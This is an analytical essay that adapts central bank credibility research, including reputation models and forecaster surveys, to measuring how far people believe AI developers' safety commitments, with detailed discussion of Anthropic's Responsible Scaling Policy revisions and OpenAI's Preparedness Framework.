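# Measuring whether AI developers' safety commitments are believed, using methods from central bank credibility research

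## How central banks came to measure whether they are believed

A central bank's credibility is the degree to which outsiders expect it to keep its promises, above all its promise about inflation. Credibility differs from compliance, which is whether the bank kept its promise, because a bank may hit its target when nobody expected it to or miss when everybody trusted it. Over about four decades, economists have built tools for measuring credibility. They survey forecasters, infer expectations from the prices of bonds and swaps, and track how far those expectations move when news arrives. Companies that build advanced AI systems now make public promises about safety, and governments promise to regulate those companies, so the same tools might be able to measure how far people believe these promises. The tools grew out of a problem in monetary theory and are hard to understand without it.

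### Targets and expectations

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. An inflation target is a rate that a central bank announces in advance and commits to reaching, mainly by raising or lowering interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2 per cent over the longer run and put a number on its objective only in 2012, as Mouabbi notes in *Measuring the anchoring of inflation expectations* (2018).

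Inflation expectations are what people think inflation will be. They matter because firms and workers set many prices and wages in advance. A union that bargains in January and expects prices to rise by 5 per cent over the year will ask for a 5 per cent raise so that its members' pay keeps up. An employer who agrees has higher costs and raises prices, so the expectation helps to produce the inflation. A Federal Reserve speech (2004) describes the same process in reverse. If the public believes a promise of low inflation, wage and price demands moderate, and the promise becomes easier to keep. The speech calls policymakers credible when the public believes they will keep their promises "even if they face incentives to renege".

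There is a dispute about who believes central banks. The economist Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan has argued that the Federal Reserve's credibility was the main reason inflation came down in 2022–24, because everyone knew the bank would never tolerate a spiral of wages and prices. OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026), an essay from a think tank on central banking, agrees that credibility brought inflation down but rejects this explanation of how. Surveys show that household expectations follow what people pay for things like petrol, and there is little sign that workers and shopkeepers consider the central bank's reputation before they ask for a rise or change a price. If that is right, anyone measuring credibility has to specify whose belief they are measuring. Bond traders and professional forecasters read central bank statements as part of their jobs, so high credibility among them may tell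 us very little about households.

### Why a sincere promise is tempting to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding itself in advance, even if it has good aims and understands the economy perfectly. This is because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

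Their simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need a dam. But people can see that once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build there, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, everyone gains if anyone may copy it, but inventors who foresaw that policy would have little reason to invent. Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when it is worth making today but tempting to break later.

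In monetary policy the temptation comes from surprise. Inflation that runs above what people expected lowers unemployment for a while, and it also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to one line. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expect, and b for the benefit of each point of surprise. With the weight on the cost of inflation set to one, the policymaker's loss in each period is

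½π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The first term makes inflation costly, and increasingly so as it rises. The second term subtracts the benefit of any surprise.

Suppose the bank chooses π after the public has formed its expectation, so it takes πᵉ as given. At the margin, higher inflation then adds π to the loss and subtracts b, so the bank raises inflation until π = b. The public can work this out and expects b from the start. With π = πᵉ = b, inflation is no surprise and so brings no benefit, and the loss is ½b².

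Suppose the bank promises zero inflation, the public believes it, and the bank keeps its word. Both π and πᵉ are then zero, and so is the loss. That is better than discretion, which produces 4 per cent inflation and a loss of 8 if b is 4. But once people expect zero inflation, the bank can do better still by breaking its promise and choosing π = b. Its loss is then ½b² − b², or −½b², which is a gain of 8 when b is 4. People who understand this incentive will therefore doubt the promise, even if the bank made it sincerely.

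Barro and Gordon then asked whether fear for its reputation could make the bank keep its promise. In their version, a bank that breaks a promise loses the public's trust for one period, during which everyone expects inflation of b. The bank therefore loses ½b² in the next period, which it discounts by a factor q, a number below one. With b at 4 and q at 0.9, the bank gains 8 now by cheating and loses 7.2 later, so it would cheat and nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is b(1 − q)/(1 + q), about 0.2 per cent in this example. If the bank cares less about the future and q falls to 0.5, the figure rises to 1.3 per cent. The benefit b is high in wars and recessions, so the temptation to break the promise is strongest then.

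The result depends on how long the public withholds its trust after a breach, which Barro and Gordon's model cannot determine. They acknowledge this weakness.

### Rival meanings of "credible"

Once the theory included expected inflation as a variable, economists had to define how it would show that people believed the central bank. They gave different answers, which require different data.

The simplest measure of credibility is how close people's expectations are to the announced plan. *Central bank credibility and inflation expectations* (Issler and Soares, 2023) reviews several measures of this kind, including Lars Svensson's proposal to use the distance between expected inflation and the target. Issler and Soares start from a definition they regard as uncontroversial, taken from *Central Bank Credibility* (Blinder, 1999), under which a bank has credibility when the public expects it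 to keep its word. Closeness is easy to compute wherever there is a published target and a survey of expectations, but it can mislead. With a 2 per cent target, forecasters may expect 2 per cent inflation because they foresee a weak economy, even if they have no faith in the bank.

Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, defined credibility as the speed with which the public recognises a change in the policymaker's aims. In their model, those aims drift over time and only the policymaker knows them. Because control of the money supply is imprecise, the public cannot tell whether fast money growth reflects a new aim or an error, and learns only gradually. Credibility is lower when control is less precise. It is also lower when aims are more stable, presumably because people who think the aims seldom change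 will attribute a surprise to error. Unlike in everyday usage, a bank can be trusted and still have low credibility in this sense, if it has become more tolerant of inflation and the public has not yet noticed. The model also gives policymakers a reason to prefer imprecise control, since ambiguity lets them surprise the public when they most want to.

A third approach treats credibility as a belief about what sort of policymaker is in charge. Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, a working paper that reached print the following year, brought it into monetary economics from game theory. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, worked through a version with two types. One type can bind itself and always delivers zero inflation. The other cannot, but may imitate the first for a while to keep expectations low. Let α be the probability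 the public gives to the committed type, and p the chance that an uncommitted policymaker would deliver zero inflation this period anyway. After a period of zero inflation, Bayes' rule moves the belief to

α / (α + (1 − α)p).

Suppose the public initially puts the probability that a central bank is committed to low inflation at α = 0.5. A year of low inflation raises α to only 0.56 if a pretender would have kept inflation low with probability 0.8, but to 0.83 if that probability was 0.2. A single period of high inflation lowers α to zero. A record of low inflation is therefore stronger evidence of commitment when a pretender would have been less likely to produce it.

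In Barro's equilibrium, when the public starts out doubtful, an unbroken record raises its belief that the policymaker is committed only towards (1 + r)/2, where r is the discount rate per period. That is 52.5 per cent when r is 5 per cent. Belief rises no further because by then everyone knows that a pretender would be about to stop pretending. This doubt reduces output even under an honest policymaker, because inflation keeps coming in below what people expected. Backus and Driffill similarly find that an attempt to bring inflation down can cause a recession even if every price is free to adjust.

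### What central bankers thought would make people believe them

Much of this theory pointed towards devices that tie the policymaker's hands, such as a binding rule or a contract that penalises failure. Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, asked practitioners whether they agreed. The sample was 84 central bankers, with a comparison group of academic economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research network. The questionnaire offered seven reasons why credibility might matter and then seven ways of building it. Respondents rated each way from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (of the utmost importance). The mean scores were these:

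| Way to establish or maintain credibility | Central bankers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| A history of doing what it says it will do | 4.58 | 4.30 |
| Independence | 4.51 | 3.99 |
| A history of fighting inflation | 4.15 | 3.83 |
| Openness and transparency | 4.13 | 3.44 |
| Small government deficit or debt | 3.92 | 3.27 |
| A rule that constrains decisions | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| Personal loss for governors if inflation is too high | 2.15 | 1.95 |

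The central bankers and the economists ranked the seven items in the same order. All but one of the central bankers rated a central bank's history of keeping its word as "quite important" or higher, as did 47 of the 51 economists who answered. Independence came second, though the difference was not statistically significant among the central bankers. Both items scored far higher than measures that tie a central bank's hands. The economists rated binding rules even lower than the central bankers did, although they had no personal stake in avoiding them.

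Respondents also distinguished a central bank's record of honesty from its record of toughness on inflation. Their ratings for the two were only weakly correlated, at between 0.23 and 0.33. A bank can be known for toughness without fully earning a reputation for honesty. For example, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had an excellent record against inflation but a patchy one at hitting its own announced targets for money growth.

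The central bankers agreed with all seven reasons why credibility matters. They favoured the arguments that it helps to lower inflation with less harm to the economy, keep inflation low afterwards, defend the currency and justify public support for an independent bank. The economists rated the last of these much lower, at 3.19 against the central bankers' 4.34.

This evidence shows what central bankers think makes other people believe them, but it doesn't include those people's own views. *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* (2004) partly fills this gap by putting similar questions to private-sector economists, who are closer to being the audience. They too chose a history of honesty and a high level of independence as sources of credibility, and they named the Federal Reserve as the most credible bank. Credibility remains a concern for central bankers. Ehrmann (2024) reports that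 more than 70 per cent of surveyed central bank policymakers call credibility and trust an "extremely important" aim of communication.

### From theory to regular measurement

Measurement became much easier when central banks began to announce inflation targets in the early 1990s, because outsiders had a public number to compare with their own expectations. Svensson proposed a first test in 1993, which used bond yields to check whether investors expected inflation to meet the target. The measures now in use fall into three groups.

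In surveys, forecasters, firms or households report the inflation they expect, either as a single figure or as probabilities for several ranges. Market prices, such as those of inflation-linked bonds and swaps, show what investors will pay for protection against inflation, but they also include compensation for risk and for holding assets that are hard to sell. Researchers also check whether long-run expectations jump when surprising economic data comes out.

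Central banks hope to find anchored expectations, meaning long-run expectations that stay close to the announced target and hardly move in response to short-run news. Mouabbi points out that a steady average forecast can hide much uncertainty around it, so economists do not all measure anchoring the same way.

Issler and Soares measured the credibility of Brazil's central bank for each month from January 2007 to April 2017. They used the bank's survey of professional forecasters to estimate the inflation that people expected a year ahead, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, and counted the bank as credible in any month when its inflation target fell inside the interval. The bank met this test in 65 per cent of months and failed it for a long stretch from mid-2013 to mid-2016. Some earlier indices, computed for the same bank over the same years, missed important episodes in which this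 one shows a loss of credibility, so the choice of index can affect whether a bank is judged credible.

King and Lu fitted a reputation model to data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found evidence of policy without commitment before 1980 and with commitment afterwards.

### Promises by AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, and its voluntary safety commitments are public promises about how it will keep those models from doing serious harm. Many of these promises take the conditional form described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, then stated safeguards must be in place. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety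 Commitments at that year's AI Seoul Summit, and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines their pledge to assess risks at those stages. Before the trigger, the event that makes a conditional promise binding, the developer gives up little by making the promise and may win goodwill from regulators, customers and recruits, but afterwards keeping it can mean pausing while rivals advance. This looks like the time inconsistency that central banks face, although the developer gains by outpacing competitors and the central bank by surprising the public. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a strong incentive for each actor to defect once others hold back, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market pushes others to follow. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development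 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental support, though the race was short and stylised and the main findings came from exploratory analysis. According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, Anthropic has already moved away from the unilateral hard stop in its earlier policy.

A limited search, up to December 2026, found no regular record of how likely forecasters, investors or the public think a given AI developer is to keep a given safety commitment. AI research sometimes uses "credible" in a different sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for instance, discusses credible commitments as a way for an untrusted party to make cooperation possible, and does not track anyone's belief over time.

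The closest thing to a data series on these commitments measures compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public information to score companies on what they have done to fulfil the pledges they made from 2023 onwards. Eleven companies scored 0 per cent on one of those pledges. Much about the companies' conduct remains uncertain because the scheme had no mechanism for monitoring them or reporting their progress to the public. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also tracks what developers did after making their promises. A company could score well on compliance even if most outsiders expected it to abandon a commitment when the time came to act on it. That expectation would be revealed only by asking outsiders or observing a price they were willing to pay.

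## Turning a safety commitment into a question that can be forecast

An inflation target is a number, usually with a time horizon, and official statistics later show whether the central bank hit it. Safety commitments seldom take that form. If a developer promises to release its models responsibly, two people who disagree about whether it will keep its word may be unable to settle the matter even after the release. To measure belief in such a promise, researchers must first turn it into a yes-or-no question that an observer could later answer.

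### The parts of a commitment

A forecaster needs to know five things about a conditional promise:

- The trigger might be a model becoming able to help an amateur build a biological weapon.
- The promised action is what the developer will then do, such as withholding the model until safeguards are ready.
- The deadline is the date by which the developer must act, or the length of time for which it must hold back.
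- The judge of compliance decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the developer's response was good enough.
- The amendment clause sets out who may change the promise, on what grounds and with how much notice.

Developers usually state a trigger and an action, but they tend to leave out a deadline and to judge their own compliance. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. A forecaster who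 says that OpenAI will keep this promise may therefore be predicting only that OpenAI will say it has kept it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the policy as the first framework of its kind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models. Its central clause, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed Anthropic to pausing scaling or delaying deployment if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

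This commitment had a trigger and an action, but Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood such models better. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 (October 2024) widened the exception to allow weaker safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments were conditional in principle, although this exception was in a footnote.

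Anthropic also changed other terms. In version 2.0 it stopped naming its tests in advance and lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, having finished one round three days late. In version 2.1 (March 2025) it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In version 2.2 (May 2025), released the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That may be right, but the timing matters to a forecaster because a developer has the most reason to revisit the wording of a commitment when it is about to take effect.

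On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the point at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company (Anthropic, 2026). It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped that threshold.

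### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and it stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It also moved its next security goal, protection against hackers working for a state, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place.

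Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promised more disclosure. The company would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report giving its reasons for going ahead despite the risks. Outside experts would review a Risk Report if it covered a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and if Anthropic had cut important information from the public version.

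Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

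When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest standard of model security "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic put most weight on competition, arguing that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument describes time inconsistency from the promiser's point of view. As a further reason for the rewrite, Williams and Freund mention that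 the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have been so burdensome.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but credits it with admitting in advance that it would not keep them. The policy's text had always allowed revision, but Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They still prefer an open change to a promise that the company would not have kept, and they liked the new version more as they studied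 it, mainly because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

The dispute is about whether the promise included the right to amend it. If it did, Anthropic used a power it had openly reserved. If listeners had good reason to think the pause commitment was fixed, then withdrawing it before it was triggered broke the promise. A measure of belief can leave this question open, but it has to record withdrawing a commitment separately from violating one still in force. Counting only violations of the text in force would miss the removal of the pause commitment, which many outsiders regard as the most important event in the policy's history.

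Some of those outsiders had doubted the promise long before the change. Williams and Freund say the change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, denied ever having had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. But they said this after the change, when having been sceptical made them look good, so a survey in 2024 would have been much better evidence of whether people believed the promise.

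Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) clarified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one requires greater skill, because the model must be able to replace scarce human experts, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough.

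Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the automated research threshold again. Under this version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace level or falling. This was still the current version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). A forecaster who gave a probability in March that Anthropic would cross its "automated research threshold" was therefore forecasting a different event from one who answered the same question in August.

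### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI announced the second version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but a limited search in December found no published successor. The table compares the 2025 text with the first of the two promises to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

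| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A model reaches a High or Critical capability threshold |
| Promised action | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | At High, no deployment until the risks are sufficiently small; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
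| Deadline | None; the duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | None; the duty lasts until the risks are sufficiently small |
| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Amendment | These two officers propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust; publication by the day they take effect | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections |

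OpenAI's trigger is easier to forecast because it depends only on OpenAI's model, while Anthropic's also depends on what its rivals are about to do, which outsiders can hardly observe. OpenAI has also shown that a company will sometimes declare its own trigger. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, designated one of the company's models, Astra, as Critical for the first time because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

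A question about whether OpenAI would make such a designation by the end of 2026 would have been easy to resolve, but a poor measure of OpenAI's restraint. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had already slowed its scaling, with a two-week pause, when its evidence about Astra was still preliminary. A forecaster who looked only at what OpenAI did after the designation would have missed that pause.

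Neither company lets an outsider make the final decision. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Reports from such assessors could help settle a forecasting question even when the company makes the final decision.

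Both companies can also change which dangers their commitments cover. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes the clause about rivals, which means that a forecast about OpenAI depends partly on what its least careful competitor does.

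Anthropic's most precise statements are now in its Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty did. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027, named a test (a report comparing the two sets of findings) and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October. Forecasters could have estimated the probability of Anthropic meeting this goal on time, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had. But the company describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and its promises to delay a model, which would cost far more to keep, have no date.

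### A worked example

Suppose Developer A, a frontier developer, promises not to release any model that crosses a stated capability threshold until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards. The trigger for the forecast is a model crossing the threshold before the evaluator has approved its safeguards. If approval came first, Developer A could keep its promise without delaying the release, and we would learn nothing about its resolve.

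Forecasters look a year ahead. They put the chance of the trigger at 0.5. They put the revision risk, the chance that Developer A rewrites or withdraws the promise before the trigger occurs, at 0.2. If the promise is still in force at that point, they think Developer A will honour it with probability 0.7. Belief in compliance is the probability that the promise is both in force and honoured, given that the trigger occurs:

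(1 − 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.56.

The chance that anyone will actually see the promise delay a release is lower, because the trigger may not occur:

0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28.

If the threshold is so distant that the chance of the trigger is only 0.05, but the forecasters trust Developer A just as much as before, the chance of a delayed release falls to 0.028.

| What happens during the year | Trigger chance 0.5 | Trigger chance 0.05 |
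|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.50 | 0.950 |
| Trigger, but Developer A has already revised the promise | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Trigger, promise in force, Developer A breaks it | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Trigger, promise in force, Developer A delays the release | 0.28 | 0.028 |

Forecasters may think a pause is unlikely because they doubt the trigger will occur, even if they believe the commitment. Mowshowitz mentions a market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, which had fallen to about zero by April 2026. The price alone doesn't show whether traders doubted the company or doubted that the trigger would occur. Asking forecasters for the probability of the trigger too, and dividing the probability of a pause by it, separates these doubts. Here 0.28 / 0.5 and 0.028 / 0.05 both give 0.56. Division works badly when the trigger is unlikely, because the result is sensitive to rounding.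 Forecasters who round 2.8 per cent to 2 or 3 would imply a belief of 0.4 or 0.6, so for unlikely triggers it is better to ask directly what Developer A would do if the trigger occurred.

The calculation assumes that revision risk is independent of the trigger, so forecasters would still put it at 0.2 if they knew the threshold was about to be crossed. Anthropic's history gives some reason to doubt this. If the revision risk is 0.35 in years when the trigger occurs and 0.05 in other years, a trigger chance of 0.5 still gives an average of 0.2, but belief in compliance falls to 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46. The 0.7 is already conditional on the promise having survived. This is appropriate because a developer that could have rewritten a promise but didn't may be more likely to keep it.

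Revision risk also has to mean the risk of a change to the specific clause in question. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, but only one of those revisions removed the pause commitment, so counting new versions would greatly overstate the risk to any single promise.

The same 0.56 can come from very different opinions of Developer A. Forecasters might be certain that the company would honour whatever text was in force, but see a 0.44 chance that it would revise the text first. Someone deciding whether to press for a longer notice period or for an outside judge would want to know which opinion forecasters held.

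A delayed release is also weak evidence that a developer kept a promise, since developers delay releases for many reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's steps as voluntary. The 0.28 covers only delays that the promise required.

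### Draft questions

Some natural wordings would produce answers that nobody could interpret:

- "Will Developer A honour its safety commitments in 2027?" This has no trigger and no judge. Someone who expects no model to reach the threshold can answer yes without trusting the company at all.
- "Will Developer A pause in 2027?" This mixes the trigger with the response to it, and a pause for lack of computing power would count.
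- "Will Developer A release a model without adequate safeguards?" Developer A and its critics would disagree about "adequate" after the event just as they do now.

It is better to ask three questions in sequence. If the answer to one is no, the next is void. The probabilities in brackets are from the worked example.

1. "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a Developer A model cross threshold X, as worded on 1 January 2027, before the named evaluator has approved its safeguards? A public statement by Developer A or the evaluator by 31 March 2028 settles the question." (0.5)
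2. "When the model crosses the threshold, will Developer A's published policy still contain the promise to withhold it, in terms no weaker than on 1 January 2027?" (0.8)
3. "Will Developer A keep the model from all customers until the evaluator approves the safeguards? A model still withheld on 31 December 2027 counts as yes." (0.7)

The organiser should save a copy of the policy on the first day and appoint someone in advance to decide what "no weaker" means. A separate question should cover the company's internal use of the model, because some of the dangers these policies address arise before customers have access.

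Questions about real promises can follow the same pattern:

- "Will Anthropic publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027?" The date comes from the company's October roadmap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The question is easy to settle, but publishing a document is cheap, so the answer would say little about whether Anthropic would hold back a model.
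- "On 31 December 2027, will Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contain a promise to delay development and deployment when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model?" This isolates revision risk, and anyone can check the answer, because Anthropic publishes each version with a log of changes.
- "If OpenAI publishes a new Preparedness Framework by 31 December 2027, will it still rule out deploying a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks?" This also concerns revision, and it is void if OpenAI publishes nothing.

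## What surveys of forecasters can show

Central banks put questions about their promises to professional forecasters, who are mostly economists at banks and research institutes. Researchers have developed several ways to use the answers to measure how far the promises are believed, and most of these methods can be adapted to Developer A.

### How a forecaster survey works

The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1999. Every quarter it asks for forecasts at several horizons, the longest about five years ahead. The longest horizon matters most for credibility because a jump in oil prices can push inflation off target next year whatever the bank does, but within five years the bank has time to respond. A forecaster who still expects inflation to be off target then presumably doubts the bank's will or ability to meet it.

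Forecasters can give a point forecast, which is a single number, or they can divide 100 per cent of probability among ranges of inflation, known as bins. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 per cent to inflation of 1 to 1.5 per cent, 50 per cent to 1.5 to 2, and 20 per cent to 2 to 2.5. Researchers usually treat the probability in each bin as if it all sat at the midpoint. Write pⱼ for the probability in bin j and mⱼ for its midpoint. Then

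mean = Σ pⱼmⱼ and variance = Σ pⱼ(mⱼ − mean)².

Here the mean is 1.70 per cent, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.35 percentage points. A point forecast of 1.7 would not have shown that uncertainty. Dovern and Kenny (2020) also point out in *Anchoring Inflation Expectations in Unconventional Times* that nobody knows whether forecasters who give a point forecast are reporting their mean, their median or the outcome they think most likely. When forecasters assign probabilities to bins instead, many round them to multiples of five or ten, which can bias estimates of the spread.

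The ECB surveys the same panel each round, so researchers can see whether individual forecasters change their minds. But panel members join, leave and skip rounds, which alone can change the average.

### Five ways to measure belief in a target

The simplest measure is |πᵉ − π*|, the distance between the mean long-run inflation forecast, πᵉ, and the inflation target, π*.

Bomfim and Rudebusch (1997), in *Opportunistic and Deliberate Disinflation Under Imperfect Credibility*, used a weight instead. They assumed that people form their long-run expectation by averaging the target with last year's inflation, π(t−1):

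πᵉ = λπ* + (1 − λ)π(t−1).

If λ is 1, people expect the target. If it is 0, they ignore the target and expect more of what they have just had. Solving for the weight gives

λ = (πᵉ − π(t−1)) / (π* − π(t−1)).

If the target is 2 per cent, inflation was 4 per cent last year and expected inflation is 2.5 per cent, the weight λ is 0.75. Bomfim and Rudebusch offer two interpretations. Everyone may think the bank has a 75 per cent chance of reaching its target, or three-quarters of people may be sure that it will and the rest sure that it won't. λ is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It also can't be computed when last year's inflation was on target, because the denominator is then zero.

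Bomfim and Rudebusch used λ in simulations of the US economy and tested several assumptions about how a central bank gains or loses credibility. In one, λ falls as past inflation strays from the target. In another, λ depends on the inflation forecast for the coming year, so a bank can gain credibility by acting before inflation has come down. They doubted that an announcement alone would achieve much. They also distinguished doubt that the target is the bank's real goal from doubt that the bank can reach it.

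Disagreement is the standard deviation of forecasts across people:

√[(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²],

where xᵢ is the forecast of person i, x̄ is the mean and N is the number of people. This is different from the uncertainty within one person's forecast. Ten forecasters may all be certain and all disagree.

The probability inside a band around the target is the sum of pⱼ over the bins in the band. The forecaster above gives a 70 per cent probability to inflation between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. Mouabbi and two co-authors proposed this measure because it falls both when forecasts are confident but far from the target and when they are close to the target but very uncertain. They found that the probability was higher in the euro area than in the United States for most of 1999–2016, but the gap had closed by the end of that period.

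Pass-through is how far a long-run forecast moves when a short-run forecast moves. Researchers estimate it as the slope β in

change in long-run forecast = α + β × (change in short-run forecast) + error.

If expectations are well anchored, β is close to zero.

### The euro area after the financial crisis

Dovern and Kenny applied several of these measures to the ECB's panel from 1999 to early 2017, when the bank's aim was inflation below but close to 2 per cent. They looked for the dates of lasting shifts in the average answers.

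| Five-year inflation forecasts | Before the break | After the break | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (per cent) | 1.90 | 1.69 | mid-2013 |
| Uncertainty within each forecast (percentage points) | 0.53 | 0.66 | mid-2009 |
| Skewness | 0.01 | −0.10 | start of 2010 |

The fall in the mean is small and doubtful. One of the three tests found no break in it, and the inflation rate forecasters thought most likely stayed at about 1.9 per cent throughout. The evidence for a rise in uncertainty is much stronger, since all three tests detected it. Negative skewness means forecasters saw more risk of very low than very high inflation, though again one test found no break in skewness. The probability forecasters gave to inflation between 1.5 and 2 per cent fell from above 37.5 per cent to below 32.5 per cent.

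Anyone who looked only at the mean would have concluded that little had happened. But the extra uncertainty need not mean that forecasters doubted the ECB's intentions. Interest rates were near zero, so the bank had little room to cut further, and forecasters may have thought it would take more than five years to get inflation back to target.

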